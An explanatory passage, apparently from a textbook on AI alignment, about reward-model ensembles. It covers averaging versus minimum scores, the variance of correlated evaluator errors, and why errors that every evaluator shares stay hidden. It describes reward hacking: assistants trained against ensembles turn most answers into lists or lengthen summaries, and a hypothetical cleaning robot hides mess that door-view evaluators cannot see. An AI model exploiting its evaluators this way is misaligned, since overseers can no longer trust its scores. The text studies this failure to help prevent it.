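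One study combined the scores from an ensemble of reward models by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. When used to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved true reward over a single model by up to about 30% with accurate labels and 75% with noisy ones. There was no over-optimisation with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but there was with the mean when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which considerably reduced performance.

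Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human preferences. They also varied the random seeds used in pretraining, which made the ensembles more diverse and more effective. When used to choose the best of several summaries, single reward models won an average of 85.3% of comparisons with the original policy. An ensemble with shared pretraining won 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining won 90%. Taking the lowest score generally worked less well than the other ways of combining scores.

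Some exploits survived even in the more diverse ensembles. About 8% of the answers in the assistant's preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and training for factual accuracy in another produced short summaries with fewer numbers. All the models in each ensemble rewarded these habits, so averaging their scores didn't remove the incentive.

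Afrin and Shihab explain when averaging helps. Suppose J evaluators make errors with the same variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The variance of the mean score's error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

If the evaluators have no differing offsets for a given prompt, the expected variance of their scores around the mean, a measure of disagreement, is

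$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

The two quantities add up to σ², so for a given σ², less disagreement means more of the error remains after averaging. The table shows the results for five evaluators.

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left after averaging | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% of σ² | 80% of σ² |
| 0.5 | 60% of σ² | 40% of σ² |
| 0.9 | 92% of σ² | 8% of σ² |
| 1 | 100% of σ² | 0 |

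In one audit, four real reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, ensembles of reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Using five models instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other way of combining the five scores, including taking the lowest, clearly beat the plain mean. This evidence is limited because the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of problems per attempt.

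### Why agreement can be misleading

Suppose five reward models score room tidying using only the view from the door, and all are trained on the same merged labels. With enough data, they all give 0.9 to the whole group of rooms that look clean from the door, including those with hidden mess. The models don't disagree, so penalising disagreement has no effect, even when policy training has filled the group with hidden mess.

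Afrin and Shihab prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that every evaluator shares. Adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting it from every evaluator's error leaves all the scores unchanged. If each room gets five scores of 0.9, both rooms could be worth 0.9, or one could be worth 1 and the other −1. The scores fit both cases equally well, so someone has to open the cupboards to find out which is true.

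Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help either. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study ensembles of independently trained reward models in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. As the ensemble grows, the true reward of the ideal KL-penalised policy approaches the value it would have if the policy were trained on the average of all possible members. The expected difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. The ensemble approaches the ideal result if that average equals the true reward. But if the average is the robot's cell average, the true value approaches 0.10 with a penalty constant of 0.1, the same as with a single exact average.

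An ensemble can expose hidden mess if at least one model gets different observations from the rest. Suppose one model uses a camera inside the cupboards and correctly gives clean rooms 1 and hidden messes −1. If its scores are averaged with those of up to six models that only have a view from the door, honest cleaning earns more than hiding the mess. With seven or more, hiding earns more. Using the lowest score instead of the average favours cleaning however many door-view models there are, but a single model that wrongly scores clean rooms below zero would then stop the robot cleaning.
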